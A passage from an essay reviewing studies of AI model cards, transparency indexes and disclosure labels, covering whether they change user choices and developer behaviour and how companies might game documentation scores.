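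*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 235 developers, compliance specialists and members of the American public each wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full impact assessment and others from a short card. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers had designed the card, but their result is consistent with an earlier study they cite, in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones.

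A developer that lengthens its card to raise its completeness score may make the card less useful to the public. Publishing a short card that links to the full report would avoid this problem, as long as evaluators score both.

### Do they choose differently?

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two similar models for a job such as subtitling broadcasts. The participants then read an account of a real failure of such a system and a report on the models' risks, after which they could change their choice. Each person did this twice with different pairs of models, once with the risk sections from the ordinary model cards and once with fuller reports from the researchers' software.

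Three of the researchers scored how well participants explained their choices, and developers and designers gave better explanations after reading the fuller reports. The improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance. The effect on the choices themselves was small. Among developers, 82% changed their minds after the fuller report and 76% after the ordinary one, a difference of two people. Rao and colleagues had picked models of comparable quality, so changing one's mind was not an improvement. The experiment is evidence that fuller reports help people argue more carefully, but it couldn't show whether the reports help them choose better models.

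Outside the laboratory, popular models are more likely to have cards, but their popularity may be why someone wrote the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cards affect downloads by adding them to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they left alone.

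Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch, of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were exposed to it too. They are right to call for a larger randomised study.

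Downloads are also a doubtful measure of a card's success. An honest limitations section should deter some people, and a card that persuaded the wrong users to download a model would count as a success in this experiment.

The largest effect on choice comes from a much simpler disclosure, an energy label. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in Britain two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Just under half of the participants also saw a label like those on European fridges, which gave the five-star chatbot an F and the three-star chatbot a B. Of those who saw the label, 39.3% chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't.

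The label probably worked so well because people already knew how to read it, saw it when choosing, and had an alternative one click away. Few of them would have seen a model card under such conditions. They were also choosing for a short task and paying nothing, and Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in real use.

Both chatbots were the same model, GPT-4o mini. People who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied with it and rated its quality lower. The researchers call this a placebo effect, but people who choose for the environment's sake may be harder to please. The experiment shows that a label can influence a third of buyers without describing any difference between the products. A false label might be just as persuasive, so the more a disclosure affects people's choices, the more important it is for someone to check it.

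### Do developers change anything?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has prompted companies to publish information they had not disclosed before. But a company's first description of how it protects its models' weights doesn't show that the protection is new or that the index influenced it. Nobody seems to have shown that a developer paid its data workers more or used less energy because the index covers these topics.

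The evidence for outside testing is better. Crisan and colleagues cite research finding that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. In these audits, outsiders measured a fault and published it, which puts more pressure on a company than filling in its own card does.

Shen and colleagues call the distance between disclosure and change the "impact gap". One of several reasons they give for it is that readers have too much to take in. American home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending. The loan forms are only an analogy, but the experiments with short cards support the same point for AI.

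Another reason is that customers may have no alternative. Most developers train on as much of the web as they can get, and Shen and colleagues suggest that every model that writes news well may need copyrighted text. A customer who objects can then only complain or do without. The problem is less severe in some markets. Bria, for example, says it trains its image models only on licensed data. Shen and colleagues base this part of their argument on reasoning about the market, and they don't measure how many customers would switch if they could.

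Companies can also comply with uninformative text. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 Hugging Face model cards from July 2024 and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had risk text identical to that in a set of 2,672 cards. Some copying is reasonable, because a lightly modified model shares most of its parent's risks. But identical text can't help anyone choose between two models, and both cards would get full marks for it on most completeness scores.

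In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls the early Californian training-data statements "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from Evelyn Douek. He thinks even precise lists would disappoint, because they leave out why a developer made its choices. A list of scraped websites, for instance, doesn't explain how the crawler selected pages. Documentation written afterwards also turns improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see where someone might have objected. This is an opinion article, but its criticism applies to most formats that evaluators score.

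### The sesame problem

Disclosure rules can make things worse for the people they are meant to help. The American sesame rule, after which more products listed the ingredient, may be an example. Shen and colleagues cite an Associated Press report headlined "New label law has unintended effect: Sesame in more foods", which suggests that sesame was in more foods as well as on more labels. A producer that declares sesame doesn't have to keep out every trace of it. People with a sesame allergy therefore had fewer foods they could eat, even if every label was accurate.

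An AI developer has a similar choice: it can find and remove the personal information in its datasets, or it can state that all of them may contain some. The second option is cheaper, and the statement is hard to prove false. Google's "may include" wording on copyrighted material already resembles a precautionary food label. But the sesame case is only a warning by analogy, since there is no evidence yet that a disclosure law has led a developer to use more sensitive data.

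### How companies can game a score

Once a score affects sales or reputation, companies have a reason to raise it with as little work as possible. Suppose Tarn Software can earn a point either by testing its model for six weeks on applicants with career gaps or by rewriting its model card in an afternoon. If the scorer can't tell the difference, Tarn will probably rewrite the card. The score then rises without any change in the product, which makes the score less informative.

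Developers can game documentation requirements without lying. Shen and colleagues warn that developers may relabel, reprocess or cherry-pick their datasets instead of using less sensitive data. Tarn, for example, could have a language model generate new CVs from its 412,000 real ones and train only on the new ones. It could then truthfully report that its training data is synthetic, even though the real applicants' histories would still shape the model.

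Evaluators can make an index harder to game by changing its indicators. The 2025 index changed most of them, which limits what a company gains by preparing for the old ones but also makes editions harder to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a fixed core of indicators for tracking trends and change the others each year.

Random checks are more powerful, because a company doesn't know which answers it will have to prove. If an evaluator checks ten of 100 answers at random and five of the 100 are false, the chance of picking at least one false answer is

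1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.42

With only one false answer, the chance is 10%. Whether that deters anyone depends on the penalty. A company that cares only about money will make a false statement if

gain > chance of detection × penalty

If Tarn expected one false answer to bring in €50,000 and faced a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed €500,000 to deter it. The $2,500 that California could probably seek for a breach of its training-data law would not deter Tarn even if detection were certain. Loss of reputation adds to the penalty, but mainly for companies whose customers notice.

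Scorers can deal with the sesame problem by counting "may include" as no answer. Penalties for false statements don't solve it, because "may include" is rarely false. Checking also takes inspectors' time, and Shen and colleagues, citing research on restaurant grading, warn that enforcing disclosure can draw resources away from policing more harmful practices. No published study seems to have tested any of these remedies on AI documentation, so the case for them rests on auditing practice and arithmetic.

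### Are consumers the wrong readers to test?

Defenders of documentation can reply that these experiments mostly test the wrong people. Hardly anyone reads a company's accounts before buying its products, but the accounts are useful because analysts, tax inspectors and journalists read them. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosure laws for intermediaries who can interpret the details for everyone else.

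Allison-Hope and Wallace give an example of a document for specialists. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes such reports so that governments, security teams and other AI developers can spot similar threats. Whether consumers read them is irrelevant to that purpose, but Allison-Hope and Wallace offer no evidence of how often the intended readers act on them.

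Other cases support the reply better. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework only because OpenAI had published the framework. GAO used old press releases to disprove the Small Business Administration's claim that it had never used AI. One motivated reader was enough in each case, but these are individual cases, and nobody has counted the documents that regulators and journalists read without result or never opened.

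Specialists also have trouble with the documents they get. According to research that Bogucka and colleagues summarise, technical details often don't match the decisions that regulators and civil society groups have to make, and the real-world consequences of a risk are often unclear. Documents meant for specialists therefore still need testing, but with a different test. Researchers could give regulatory officials different versions of the same file and measure which version leads to better-chosen investigations.

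The developer's own staff may have the most power to act on documentation, and Boyd's experiment comes closest to testing how it affects them. The engineers in her experiment saw the datasheet while they were still deciding whether to use the data. If Tarn writes its model card in the week before release, its engineers may notice the same problems, but they would have to delay the product to fix them.
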